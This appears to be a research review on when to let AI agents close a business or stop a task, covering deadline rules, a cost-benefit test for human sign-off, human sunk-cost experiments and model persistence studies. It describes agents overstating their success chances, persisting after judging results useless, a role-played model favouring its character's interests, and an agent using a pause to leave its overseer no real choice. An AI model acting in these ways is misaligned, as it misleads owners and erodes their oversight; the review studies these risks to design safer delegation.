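In the earlier software project, the owner wants to close when the probability that the project is good falls to one third, but the agent would carry on until it falls to 20%. If the owner knows only that the agent's starting belief lies between 0.3 and 0.8, with every value equally likely, the best deadline is about 12 months. An agent that started at 0.46 would choose to stop at that point. An owner who knew only that the agent had started at 0.46 or higher would also stop then, so the owner does not want to change the deadline when it arrives. Guo calls this property time consistency. It matters because a deadline does not constrain an agent that expects the owner to extend it.

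The rule still lets weak projects run too long and ends the most promising ones too soon. An agent that starts at 0.4 closes by itself after about 10 months, although the owner would have stopped after 3. An agent that starts at 0.8 has to stop at month 12, although an owner with the same information would have continued until month 21. Guo found that this pattern holds in general.

In this project one success is conclusive, but in others it is only encouraging. For those projects Guo describes a "sliding deadline", which the owner extends after each success but not in response to the agent's arguments. Suppose a good project attracts a serious enquiry every five months on average and a bad one every ten months. Each enquiry then doubles the odds that the project is good, which offsets about seven months of silence, so the owner extends the deadline by that long.

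For an agent that wants to stop early, the natural limit is a minimum period before it may close. This limit is harder to keep to. According to Horner and Skrzypacz, Guo found that the best rule for such agents requires the owner to commit to it in advance. When the agent asks to close, it reveals what it knows, and the owner is tempted to make it carry on.

Both models give the agent all its private information at the start. A shop's agent learns most of what it knows by running the shop. Escobar and Zhang's *Delegating learning* (2021) analyses a closer case, in which the agent starts out knowing no more than the owner. Both models also require the owner to know how likely the various circumstances are, as in the range of 0.3 to 0.8 above. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) drops that requirement. Its owner chooses the rule with the smallest worst-case regret, and that rule sets the agent's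 limits partly at random.

### Whether a language model fits these models

The agents in both models have a steady motive that the owner knows about and good information that the owner lacks, but a language model may have neither.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that most current agents have no hidden agenda, but that this is likely to change as agents come to act for different people and organisations. For example, a company that hosts shops might supply the agent that manages them and earn a fee for every month a shop stays open. That agent could have the same late bias as the plant manager. An agent without such a stake has no reason to time its advice strategically, so the owner can ask for its forecast each month. Its forecasts may still tend to err in one direction, but the owner can correct for this without the agent changing its forecasts to offset the correction.

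The correction works only if the lean is stable. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same task at least 30 times and split their errors into bias, which repeats across attempts, and variance, which does not. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of error that came from variance. One model, Sonnet 4, gave a different answer nearly every time it was asked the same question about its own disconnection. Closing a business after months of work is a long task, so this evidence counts against treating an agent as a manager with a fixed preference. The researchers also found that combining several attempts made errors less erratic, so as a precaution an owner could give the same records to several fresh copies of the model and see whether they agree.

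The assumption of good information looks even weaker. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models estimate whether a copy of themselves would succeed, or had succeeded, at each of 100 programming tasks. After seeing the finished work, Gemini 3 Pro put the chance of success at 77% on average, when the true rate was 22%. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated 73% against 35%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% against 27%. When the models judged work in progress, Claude's confidence fell during 97% of the tasks and GPT's during 71%, but it fell about as much in the successes as in the failures.

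These were short tasks, and newer models may judge themselves better. But the result matters for Guo's rule, which lets the agent close before the deadline because an early closure shows that the agent knows something bad. If the agent gives up on good and bad projects alike, the rule will end some good projects for no benefit. The owner of such an agent should keep the deadline, which limits losses whatever causes the delay, and let the agent close earlier only on evidence that the owner can check.

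### A test for sign-off

If an agent's errors are mostly mistakes, the owner can work out more directly whether to require sign-off. Without it, the expected cost of a wrong closure is the chance that the agent is wrong times the loss. A reviewer removes the part of that cost that comes from the mistakes they catch. Sign-off is therefore worth requiring when

$$\text{chance agent is wrong}\times\text{chance reviewer catches it}\times\text{loss}\;>\;\text{cost of review, delay and wrong vetoes}$$

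Suppose an agent proposes to close a business, and there is a 5% chance that closing it would be a mistake that costs the owner $100,000. If a reviewer would catch 60% of such mistakes, requiring the reviewer's sign-off saves the owner $3,000 on average.

On the other side, the reviewer's time costs 200 dollars, and two days' delay costs 220 dollars at 110 dollars a day. The reviewer will also block some closures that were right. If they block 4% of them, and each wrong veto costs 10,000 dollars in further losses, the average cost is 0.95 × 0.04 × 10,000, or 380 dollars. The total is 800 dollars, so the owner should require sign-off.

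Now suppose the agent is about to delete a test server that would cost 500 dollars to replace. With the same probabilities, the gain is 15 dollars, which would pay for only a few minutes of an engineer's time, so the agent should go ahead.

The answer for the business is less secure than the gap between 3,000 and 800 dollars suggests.

| Change to the example | Gain from sign-off (dollars) | Cost of sign-off (dollars) | Require it? |
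|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 800 | Yes |
| Reviewer catches 10% of mistakes | 500 | 800 | No |
| Review takes 30 days | 3,000 | 3,880 | No |
| Agent is wrong 1% of the time | 600 | 816 | No |

With the original costs, a reviewer has to catch at least 16% of mistakes to be worth having. A reviewer who approves everything without reading costs less, because they spend no time and veto nothing, but the owner still pays for the delay for no benefit. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that too many prompts lead people to click "approve" by reflex. Sending a reviewer every 15-dollar question can therefore make them less likely to catch a mistake on the 3,000-dollar one. Evidence from deployed systems is needed to show how attentive reviewers are in practice.

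A slow review can do more harm than the mistake it prevents. In the third row, the reviewer is as careful as before but takes a month to reply. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on automating software security, compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the time available is shorter, a person cannot approve each action, so the owner has to either authorise the agent beforehand or not automate the action. For example, an agent that finds a shop's website leaking customers' card details has less time to act than a review would take.

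The estimated chance that the agent is wrong should come from its record, not its own confidence. An agent that is wrong 5% of the time but reports 1% would skip a review that is worth having. If the owner can reverse a mistaken step, the loss is only the cost of reversing it plus any harm in the meantime, so reversible steps rarely need sign-off.

#### Other rules for sign-off

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simpler rule. An agent should ask a human if its chance of success is too low, if the cost exceeds its spending limit, or if the action is irreversible, however little is at stake. Under this rule, the agent would have to ask before deleting the test server if nobody had a backup. The rule wastes some human attention, but it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of the loss, which helps if the agent is poor at estimating it.

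*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for the share of an agent's actions that should go ahead without review. If errors stay separate, every action should be reviewed when the expected harm from an action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and otherwise none should be. But one unreviewed error can lead to another. For example, an agent might record a refund twice in March and then recommend closure in June because sales look poor. In one worked case where errors spread, the best share to leave unreviewed is 78% when the harm is about a third of the review cost, and 8% when it is 80% of that cost. The formula treats every reviewed action as harmless, but real reviewers miss some errors, which would justify less review.

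Averages can also mislead an owner who could not survive the loss. If the agent is wrong only 0.5% of the time, sign-off on the business is worth 300 dollars and fails the test, but an owner with all their savings in the business might still want sign-off. Under the rule in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), the agent may proceed only if the expected loss is acceptable and the probability of a serious loss is below a fixed limit. The rule also lets the agent gather more information first when that is worthwhile. For the shop, a stock count might settle the question before anyone has to review it.

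### Pausing freely, closing with approval

The owner can also let the agent pause the business on its own but require approval to close it. If customers will come back after a pause, the test requires approval only for closing, since the owner would lose little from a mistaken pause but a lot from a mistaken closure.

A pause also makes the review cheaper. If it cuts the cost of waiting from 110 to 40 dollars a day, the 30-day review that cost 3,880 dollars in the table costs 1,780, and sign-off is worth requiring again. The owner also sees the pause and can reopen the shop if the agent has stopped too soon.

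This differs from the pause in most approval systems. In *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), the system suspends only the action under review, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and then proceeds as the reviewer directs. If the action were a closure, the shop would keep trading and losing money until the reviewer decided. An owner who wants trading to stop during the review has to give the agent that power separately.

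Letting an agent pause freely doesn't help when the agent carries on too long, because that agent never asks to stop. A deadline like Guo's covers this case, because the question of whether to stop goes to the owner even if the agent doesn't raise it.

The arrangement works badly when a pause destroys value. A restaurant's food spoils within days, and the customers of a payment service move to a competitor. Suppose a business is worth 60,000 dollars if it keeps running and 40,000 if it closes, and each week of pause cuts the first figure by 10% because customers leave. After four weeks the running business is worth about 39,400 dollars, so closing is now the better choice, although it was clearly the worse one when the agent paused. A careful owner who reviews the request at that point will rightly approve it.

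In that case the agent has in effect made the decision, using a power that looked harmless. The owner still formally signs off but has lost what *Behavioural feasible set*, following the economists Aghion and Tirole, calls real authority.

The remedy is to apply the sign-off test to pauses too, using the loss from a pause of realistic length. An owner could let the agent pause the business for up to three days, after which it reopens automatically unless the owner extends the pause. The owner also needs to limit how often the agent may do this, because ten short pauses can drive away as many customers as one long one. If the business cannot stop even for a day, the owner could let the agent cut spending or refuse new orders, but require the same approval for a full pause as for a closure.

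## How people misjudge when to quit: experiments

When an agent proposes to close a business, the owner will often ask a person to approve the closure. Researchers also judge language models' decisions by comparing them with people's. Both practices depend on how well people judge when to quit. Most experiments were designed to find out why people carry on too long, and only a few could also detect people who quit too soon.

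### Money and effort already spent

Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 one to Wisconsin, and then noticed that both were on the same weekend. They could not return or sell either ticket, and they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more. Of the 61 students, 33 chose Michigan.

Arkes and Blumer also ran a test with real money at a university theatre. They sold 60 season tickets in random order, some at the full price of 15 dollars and some at a discount of 2 or 7 dollars. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. This evidence is thin because each group had fewer than 20 people and the early differences were significant only on a one-sided test. The larger discount also had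 almost the same effect as the smaller one, which is odd if the effect depends on the amount spent.

Arkes and Blumer found their largest effect with a question about an aircraft company. One group of students read that the company had nearly finished a 10-million-dollar project to build a plane that radar cannot detect, when a rival began selling a better one. Of these 48 students, 41 would spend the last 10% of the money. Another group read that the company had not started and could build such a plane for 1 million dollars. Only 10 of 60 would go ahead. Arkes and Blumer wondered whether a 1-million-dollar plane had sounded too cheap to be any good, so they raised the price to 10 million dollars for another group, and again 10 of 60 would go ahead.

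But neither comparison isolates the effect of past spending. Students with the unfinished plane could get a 10-million-dollar plane for about 1 million more. The other students would have paid 1 million for a 1-million-dollar plane, or 10 million for a 10-million-dollar one. Someone who ignored sunk costs might still think only the unfinished plane was a good deal, so the gap between 85% and 17% probably overstates the sunk-cost effect.

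*Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) reports a cleaner test of whether people hold on to something because they worked for it. Online participants counted letters in blocks of Latin text under a time limit, and those who did well enough earned a lottery with a 10% chance of winning $10. The experimenters then unexpectedly offered to swap it for a lottery with a 20% chance of the same prize. Swapping was free, and the work gave no information about either lottery, so participants had no financial reason to refuse. Of the 268 people who had earned the 10% lottery, 62 (23%) kept it.

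People sometimes hold on to things just because they own them, which economists call the endowment effect. To measure this, Ronayne and colleagues gave the worse lottery to 197 other people who had done no work for it, and 7% of them kept it. None of the 25 people who simply chose between the two lotteries picked the worse one. Having worked for the lottery therefore raised the share who kept it by about 16 percentage points. Participants who did better on puzzles where the quick answer is wrong were less likely to make this mistake.

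Other results for effort and time are less consistent. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) describe a series of replications that found no sunk-cost effect for mental effort. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, cite an earlier finding that the effect is weaker for time than for money. Real stakes may also change the result. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (Economics and Business Review, 2021) describe a 2020 experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same participants showed a sunk-cost effect in imaginary scenarios and the reverse in a behavioural task. Questionnaires may therefore not reliably show what a reviewer would do with an owner's money.

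### Judging a project that one started

Barry Staw's 1976 experiment tested whether people stick with a failing project because they chose it themselves. Staw had 240 students make financial decisions for an imaginary company. Some first gave $10 million to one of the company's two divisions, while the rest read that another financial officer had made that choice. All then saw five years of results, which were either good or bad for the chosen division, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

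Students who had made the first choice themselves gave the chosen division more money than students who had not, by about half a standard deviation. Students also gave more after bad results than after good ones, and they gave the most to failing divisions they had picked themselves. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. Researchers have since given Staw's task to language models.

Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues repeated the experiment with 400 people online and confirmed only part of the original result (*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, 2025). The table shows the average amount, in millions of dollars, that participants gave to the division that had received the first investment.

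| Results since the first investment | Participant made the first choice | Another officer made it |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 11.5 | 9.0 |
| Bad | 8.4 | 7.0 |

Participants again gave more to a division they had chosen themselves. But they gave less after bad results, and even those who had made the first choice gave a failing division less than half of the money. Białek and colleagues found that who had made the first choice made no difference among their 365 Polish-speaking participants. They had left out a step in which Staw's students justified that choice, which might explain some of the disagreement.

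Staw's task also has no right answer, since nobody knows how either division would perform in future, and people who choose a division may like it better. Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2023) dealt with both problems in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* by using a card game based on poker, with real money and odds the researchers could calculate.

In their second experiment, 49 people each played 150 hands. After the first bet on a hand, a player could stop and keep 100 points or bet them on one last card for a chance to win 300. Betting again was the better choice whenever the chance of losing was below two thirds. The player had made the first bet on some hands, and on others a computer had made it, either at random or according to the odds, and the player knew which. Before the game, the players had said which hands they would back.

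Players were more likely to bet again on hands they had started, whether the hand was good or bad and whether or not they had liked it beforehand. The next table shows how often they made each mistake, estimated from the equation Doerflinger and colleagues fitted to the results. It covers hands the player had wanted to back. A good hand here has a 20% chance of losing, and a bad hand 90%.

| Who made the first bet | Player stops on a good hand | Player bets again on a bad hand |
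|---|---|---|
| The player | 4% | 55% |
| Computer, by the odds | 10% | 40% |
| Computer, at random | 13% | 35% |

People who took over a hand were less likely to keep betting on a bad one but more likely to quit a good one. Stopping on a good hand loses a player 140 points on average, while betting again on a bad one loses 70. If half the hands were good and half bad, players would lose about 22 points a hand on those they had started and 21 on those they took over from the random computer. The losses would be equal if about 47% of the hands were bad. On these figures, a newcomer is a better judge than the person who started the projects if about half or more of them are failing, but a worse one if most are sound.

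A third experiment, with 80 people online, gave similar results and also tested the effect of wording. Half the players read outcomes described as gains from zero, and the other half as losses from a starting sum, although the payouts were identical. Players who read about losses were more likely to bet again. An agent's report that stresses how much the owner stands to lose could have the same effect on a reviewer.

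### Leaving a business, a job or an idea

Sandri, Schade and colleagues (2010), in *Holding on for too long?*, asked entrepreneurs and other participants to decide when to give up a project whose returns rose and fell by chance, then compared their choices with the option-value benchmark. Most stayed longer than a comparison of average returns would justify, which suggests they understood that waiting has value. But most also stayed longer than the benchmark. The entrepreneurs behaved much like the other participants, so experience of running a business may not protect a reviewer from this error.

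People may also be slow to make changes in their own lives. In *Heads or Tails*, Steven Levitt (2021) invited people who could not make up their minds to decide by coin toss, and they made more than 20,000 tosses. On important questions, such as whether to leave a job or a partner, people whose toss came up in favor of a change were more likely to make one, and were happier six months later, than people whose toss came up against it.

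The coin toss was random, but people chose whether to follow it. If they followed it mainly when they already expected to gain from a change, the benefit for everyone else would be smaller. They also chose whether to answer the later surveys, and those who were pleased with the outcome may have been more likely to reply. The result applies best to people who are nearly undecided, so it may apply to a reviewer considering a borderline closure but not to one reviewing a clearly healthy business.

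Training can change how often people quit. Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues (2020) ran a trial with 116 Italian start-ups in which all the founders took a business course, but only some learned to state their ideas as hypotheses and test them. The founders with this extra training switched to a different idea more often but were no more likely to give up in the early stages. In a later replication by Camuffo and colleagues, which covered 759 firms in four trials, the training made founders more likely to abandon their ideas. Neither study could show how the abandoned ideas would have done, so some of the extra closures may have been premature.

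### Advice from a language model

A reviewer could ask a language model for a second opinion. The Behavioural Insights Team, a research company that began inside the British government, tested whether such advice reduces people's biases. Its *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports the answers of 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States.

In the sunk-cost question, participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting when a library offered them a better room for free. Half had paid a non-refundable 300 dollars (or pounds), and half had paid only a deposit of 30 and owed the other 270 on the day. Among people without a model, the share who kept the hotel was 29 percentage points higher if they had paid in full. The gap was 16 points among people who had to consult the model before answering. It did not shrink significantly for people who could choose whether to consult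 the model, or for those whose model responded only with questions.

The hotel question is flawed because people who had paid only the deposit would have had to spend another 270 to keep the booking. Part of the 29-point gap may therefore reflect a sensible reluctance to spend more. Many people also dropped out of the groups that had to use the model. About 94% of those who didn't have to use it finished, compared with 70% of the group that improved. BIT warns that the effect could shrink a lot or even reverse if the people who dropped out differed enough from those who stayed.

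Consulting the model made participants less likely to reject a taxi route because of one unlucky trip, but more susceptible to a decoy in a question about magazine subscriptions. A decoy is a plainly inferior option that makes a similar one look better. A reviewer who gets both a list of options and advice on it from models could be misled in the same way. After BIT removed the model, the groups no longer differed significantly on a new sunk-cost question, so the benefit did not last.

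### Choosing a reviewer

An owner who founded a business is likely to resist closing it, which makes them a useful check on an agent that quits too soon but a poor check on one that carries on too long. A newcomer would allow more closures, both correct and mistaken.

The sign-off test shows how this could affect the choice of reviewer. In the earlier example, an agent's proposal to close a business had a 5% chance of being a mistake that would cost 100,000 dollars, and each wrong veto cost 10,000. Suppose a founder reviewed such proposals the way the card players treated hands they had started, and a newcomer reviewed them the way the players treated hands they took over from the random computer. The founder would catch 96% of mistaken closures but block 55% of correct ones, so the review would save 4,800 dollars on average and cost about 5,650. The newcomer's review would save 4,350 and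 cost about 3,750, so only the newcomer's would be worth having. These rates come from a card game with 49 players, so an owner should check them against a real reviewer's record before relying on them.

A newcomer may still be subject to the sunk-cost effect. In an experiment in *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, people persisted more when a partner had put in the effort. They also persisted more when they believed the partner could see their decision, so a reviewer who has to face the founder afterwards may be less willing to approve a closure. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, from a database of replications, lists mixed results for a 2022 study of whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records a failed attempt to replicate the finding that making people answer for their decisions reduces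 escalation, so this may not help much either.

A reviewer's own past failures could also matter. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that the effect of a past failure on later persistence depended on whether the manager had kept a bad project or dropped a good one.

The reviewer also needs forecasts from someone who has not already spent money on the project. Arkes and Blumer asked students to estimate the radar-proof plane's chance of financial success. Students told the plane was partly built gave an average estimate of 41%, compared with 34% among those told that work had not started. People can exploit this bias. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start building plants before opponents noticed, because he believed nobody would stop them once construction was under way. An agent that spends heavily before asking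 for approval could bias a reviewer in the same way, so the owner should require sign-off before large commitments as well as before closure.

A founder's agreement to close gives the owner stronger evidence for closing than a newcomer's does, although the founder will agree less often. In the card game, players who had started a hand themselves were about twelve times as likely to stop if it was bad as if it was good. Players who had taken over a hand from the random computer were only about five times as likely.

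## Do language models honour sunk costs? Controlled experiments

An agent deciding whether to close a shop may already have spent the owner's money on it for months. If that spending makes the agent more willing to carry on, it will tend to close the shop too late. Researchers have tested language models for this in two main ways. Some tests describe an investment and ask for a single decision, and in these, models mostly ignore past spending. Other tests put a model partway through a long task to see whether it changes course, and many models carry on with work that is making no progress.

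### Single decisions about an investment

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) reports four studies, with 6,500 trials in total, that gave Barry Staw's investment task to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. In the version closest to the original, either the model or a predecessor had put $10 million into one of two divisions, and after five years of results the model divided another $20 million between them. The table shows the average amount, in millions of dollars, that the model gave to the division that had received the first investment.

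| Results since the first investment | Model made the first choice | Predecessor made it |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 14.41 | 14.19 |
| Bad | 4.65 | 5.18 |

The model, o4-mini, gave a failing division about a quarter of the money. In the recent replication by Dhanda and colleagues, people who had made the first choice themselves gave such a division $8.4 million. People gave a failing division more if they had chosen it, while o4-mini gave it about half a million dollars less. The prompt may explain the model's lower figure, because when the model had made the first choice, the prompt included a warning that senior managers were watching and that its job depended on sound judgment.

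Staw's task has no right answer, so these figures don't show that o4-mini divided the money well. It gave a division nearly $10 million more after five years of good results than after five years of bad ones, about three times the difference found among people. If the results were mostly noise, an investor who reacted this strongly would abandon good divisions too early.

Barkett and colleagues also had o4-mini advise a vice-president who proposed a plan for the $20 million. After bad results, it never supported putting more money into the original division. But it supported moving the money to the other division in only 12.6% of trials, so it may simply have objected to most plans.

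In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested whether gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, honours sunk costs. The model read about a project, with or without a sentence about past investment, and chose whether to continue. Bose also varied whether the prompt named the psychological experiment, whether the scenario came from a textbook or was newly invented, and whether the model was given an agreeable personality, a disagreeable one or none. In nine of the 12 combinations, the sentence about past investment did not change the share of decisions to continue. In the other three, it changed that share by less than two percentage points. Bose puts the effect in people at about 35 points.

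This evidence is weaker than it looks because the text also described the project as having poor prospects and abandoning it as more cost-effective. A model can repeat that advice even if it would choose differently without it, and an agent running a real shop gets no such advice. However, Bose also cites a separate study by Pagliaro that found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects in eight models.

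Recognition of a famous experiment probably doesn't explain why gpt-oss-120B showed no sunk-cost bias. The bias didn't appear when the prompt named the sunk-cost experiment, or when it used an invented scenario without the name. Yet naming an experiment can produce a textbook bias in this model. It went along with a group's obviously wrong answer in 83% of trials when the prompt named the classic conformity experiment, and in none when it didn't.

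A yes-or-no answer can hide a small sunk-cost effect. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports 2,000 responses from an AI decision model called Jev to an investment task from Arkes and Blumer's experiments and to an edited version of it. Jev always declined to invest. But in the original task, the probability it gave to investing rose from 1% without past spending to about 6 or 7% with it. In the edited version, the probability rose from zero to about 9%. A shift of that size could change a close decision, though not a clear one. An owner testing an agent should therefore use borderline cases and record its probabilities as well as its answers.

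### Prompts that give the model a motive

o4-mini was much more likely to escalate its commitment to a failing division in pairs than alone. In 500 trials on its own, it never gave more than $8 million to a failing division that it had chosen. Barkett and colleagues also had two agents exchange three rounds of messages about the $20 million after bad results. The pairs escalated 99.2% of the time when the agents decided together as equals, and 46.2% of the time when one agent decided and the other only advised.

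It is unclear how much money the pairs gave, because the paper's figures conflict. It lists the average share for each kind of pair as 0.462 and 0.992, which are exactly the escalation rates. Those shares would average 0.728 overall, but the paper reports an overall average of 0.487. The study included no pairs that had seen good results or inherited someone else's investment, so it cannot separate the effect of past spending from a tendency of two models to agree. An owner who asks several copies of a model whether to close a business should at least collect their answers before the copies can discuss them.

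Barkett and colleagues got another high figure from a role-play in which o4-mini was a vice-president of finance who had championed one division for more than two decades. That division was now declining while its competitor gained ground, and the model had to divide $50 million between the two. On average, it gave the failing division 68.95% of the money.

The prompt gave the vice-president good reasons to favour the division regardless of past spending. Their stock options depended on it, their job and reputation were at risk, and they were going through a divorce with a child's college tuition to pay. Putting more money into the division might have helped the vice-president at the company's expense. Economists would call this a conflict of interest, like that of the plant manager who delays a closure to avoid moving house.

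The study also had no comparison group. To measure a sunk-cost effect, the researchers would have needed a second vice-president with the same stock options, job and family who was new to the division. Without that comparison, the 68.95% result shows only that o4-mini will act on the interests of a character it plays. This still matters to an owner because a prompt such as "you are the proud founder of this shop" could make an agent slower to recommend closing it.

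### Dead ends in a long search

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested whether earlier work on a dead end keeps an agent from trying something else. They wrote 200 small collections of documents about invented people and organisations, so that no model could answer from memory. In one collection, the question was which organisation the curator of the "Norwick Trials" had founded. A trail of four documents led through a delegation and its leader to the right answer. Another trail started from the organising committee and ended at an unrelated organisation.

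Before the agent began, Xiao and Yu filled its record with ten searches along the dead-end trail, formatted like the agent's own work. The agent then had 12 more actions to search or open documents. They counted it as having switched if any of its new searches returned mostly documents from the productive trail.

A long record might distract an agent whatever is in it. Xiao and Yu therefore wrote a neutral history for each collection, with ten searches about unrelated documents and almost the same length. Let $p_0$ be the share of trials in which the agent switches without any history, $p_N$ the share with the neutral history and $p_D$ the share with the dead-end history. The total drop in switching then splits exactly into two parts:

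$$p_0-p_D=(p_0-p_N)+(p_N-p_D)$$

The term $p_0-p_N$ is the effect of having any long record, and $p_N-p_D$ is the extra effect of having worked on the dead end. The table gives the figures for six of the nine models that completed this comparison.

| Model | Switches, no history | Switches, neutral history | Switches, dead-end history | Drop due to the dead end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 100% | 87% | 23.5% | 63.5 points |
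| GLM-5 | 100% | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 points |
| Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 85% | 15 points |
| Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 92% | 8 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 95% | 5 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The dead end significantly reduced switching in eight of the nine models, though the effect was modest for most of them. Length alone had a detectable effect only on Qwen3-Next. The tasks were easy, since every agent found the productive trail when it started fresh. Alternatives in a real business are less obvious, so these results may understate the problem.

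The experiment measured whether an agent changed its method, and no agent could give up the question as worthless. The equivalent in the shop would be an agent that has cut prices for six months and never tries a different product. It might keep losing money, or it might close a shop that a better method could have saved.

#### Whose work it was

People in some experiments persist more with a project they started themselves. Xiao and Yu tested for this effect in language models by summarising the ten dead-end searches in text. They told some agents that the notes described their own work and others that a previous assistant had written them. They detected no difference in switching for any of the ten models, and for eight they could rule out a difference larger than five percentage points. Qwen3-Next switched an estimated eight points less often after someone else's work, the opposite of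 the human pattern, but this difference was not statistically significant.

This matters for an owner who replaces an agent to get a fresh view. If the new agent reads its predecessor's working notes, it may follow them as closely as the predecessor would have. It is probably safer to give it the accounts and the original forecast but not the notes.

#### Dead ends that agents reached themselves

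Agents may respond differently to their own work than to a record written by researchers. In a further experiment, Xiao and Yu left the record empty and rigged the results of the agent's first five searches to favour the dead end. Many agents finished before making a search with normal results. Qwen3-Next made such a search in only 12.5% of trials, but switched in 24 of those 25 trials. Opus 5 made one in 99.5% of trials and switched in 85% of those.

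Qwen3-Next seemed stubborn when it inherited a dead end, but when it reached one on its own, it usually finished before it could show whether it would switch. This trial had no neutral comparison, and the agents that kept searching may have been the ones most willing to try something new. Still, the result is a reason not to label a model persistent based on one kind of test.

### A game with a known best choice

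*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) includes a fishing game that, unlike the experiments above, can be used to determine how much persistence would be right. In each round, the player sees offers of crab, octopus and fish and takes one. A net holds only one kind of animal, so a player who switches kinds loses everything in the net. A full net earns a point. The offers drift and sometimes jump, and switching is then often the better choice despite the loss.

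The researchers calculated how much better switching has to be before a player is as likely to switch as to stay. The best possible player scores zero. A positive score means the player holds on too long, and a negative score means the player switches too soon. The calculation is based on future work and rewards, so it accounts for a half-full net needing less work to fill.

| Player | Score (zero is best) | Average nets filled |
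|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

GPT-5 persisted longer than people did and filled about 5% fewer nets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was so persistent that the researchers couldn't calculate a score. It changed animals in only 10 of its 40 games, and once in each of those. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments to imitate people, switched too soon and filled about half as many nets as people did.

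How well the players did depended on more than persistence. Qwen3 32B persisted slightly less than people but filled fewer nets, partly because it more often chose the wrong animal after it switched. An agent that drops a failing product at the right time can still waste the owner's money by picking a bad replacement.

The game does not isolate the effect of past effort, because a player who plans badly would also hold on too long. The models date from 2025, and Molinaro and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning in their main experiment. Gemini may resemble people because its training included the human data, which were already public. But this is the only test described here with a calculated optimum that can reveal quitting too soon as well as too late. Some models quit too soon, and others quit too late.

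### Judging results useless and searching on

An agent might persist because it fails to notice that its work has stopped producing useful results. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents a search tool that could break. The agents answered questions that required facts from two paragraphs, and had eight actions to search, look up a keyword or answer. When the tool broke, it returned paragraphs from unrelated questions. In some trials it recovered after one to three failures, so an agent that gave up at the first bad result would also do worse.

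After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the copy whether the result was useful or useless, so the agent itself never saw the question. On HotpotQA, the main set of questions, the models called the broken tool's results useless 97 to 100% of the time, but most kept searching. After five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents in the main comparison answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of 284. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right from memory.

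The agents' estimates of their own chances didn't explain this either. The researchers asked copies of the agents how likely they were to succeed if they continued and if they answered at once. At 595 points, copies of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, rated answering at once as more likely to succeed, but the agent answered at only 32 of them.

#### Finding out what an agent stops on

Zhang and colleagues compared agents at the same step, because useless results accumulate over time and an agent that always answers at its sixth action could otherwise appear to be responding to them. For example, one agent might have had five useless results, while another had one useful result followed by four useless ones. The first agent's probability of answering minus the second's is positive if agents stop after an unbroken run of useless results, zero if they stop after a fixed number of steps, and negative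 if they are more likely to stop once they have found something useful.

The researchers then changed what they told the agents. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, one of the small open models. The success rate is an average over trials in which the tool worked, broke for good, recovered or broke partway through.

| What the researchers changed | Difference at the same step | Success rate |
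|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.06 | 44.8% |
| Told it that it may answer from memory | −0.32 | 42.3% |
| Also told it the number of actions left | −0.20 | 46.4% |
| Told it to answer after five useless results in a row | −0.18 | 43.9% |
| Showed it the running count of useless results | −0.15 | 42.6% |
| Made it answer after five useless results in a row | +0.33 | 47.4% |

Permission to answer from memory made Qwen3-8B quit too soon. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, the model answered 55% of questions before seeing any genuine result. Permission hardly changed the behaviour of two other small models.

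Stating a budget made the small models wait for the deadline. When the tool was broken and the budget was eight actions, the models that answered mostly did so on the eighth. When the researchers doubled the budget, they waited until the sixteenth, used about twice as many searches and did no better. Their success rates looked good only because the score didn't penalise searches. A shop owes rent for every extra month it stays open, so an agent that closes it on the last permitted day can lose most of the money that closing earlier would have saved.

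The running count is the most telling test because it showed the agent, at every step, how many results it had judged useless, with a prompt to weigh continuing against answering now. The small models still did not stop in response to the count. Giving an agent the information and the question is therefore not always enough to make it act.

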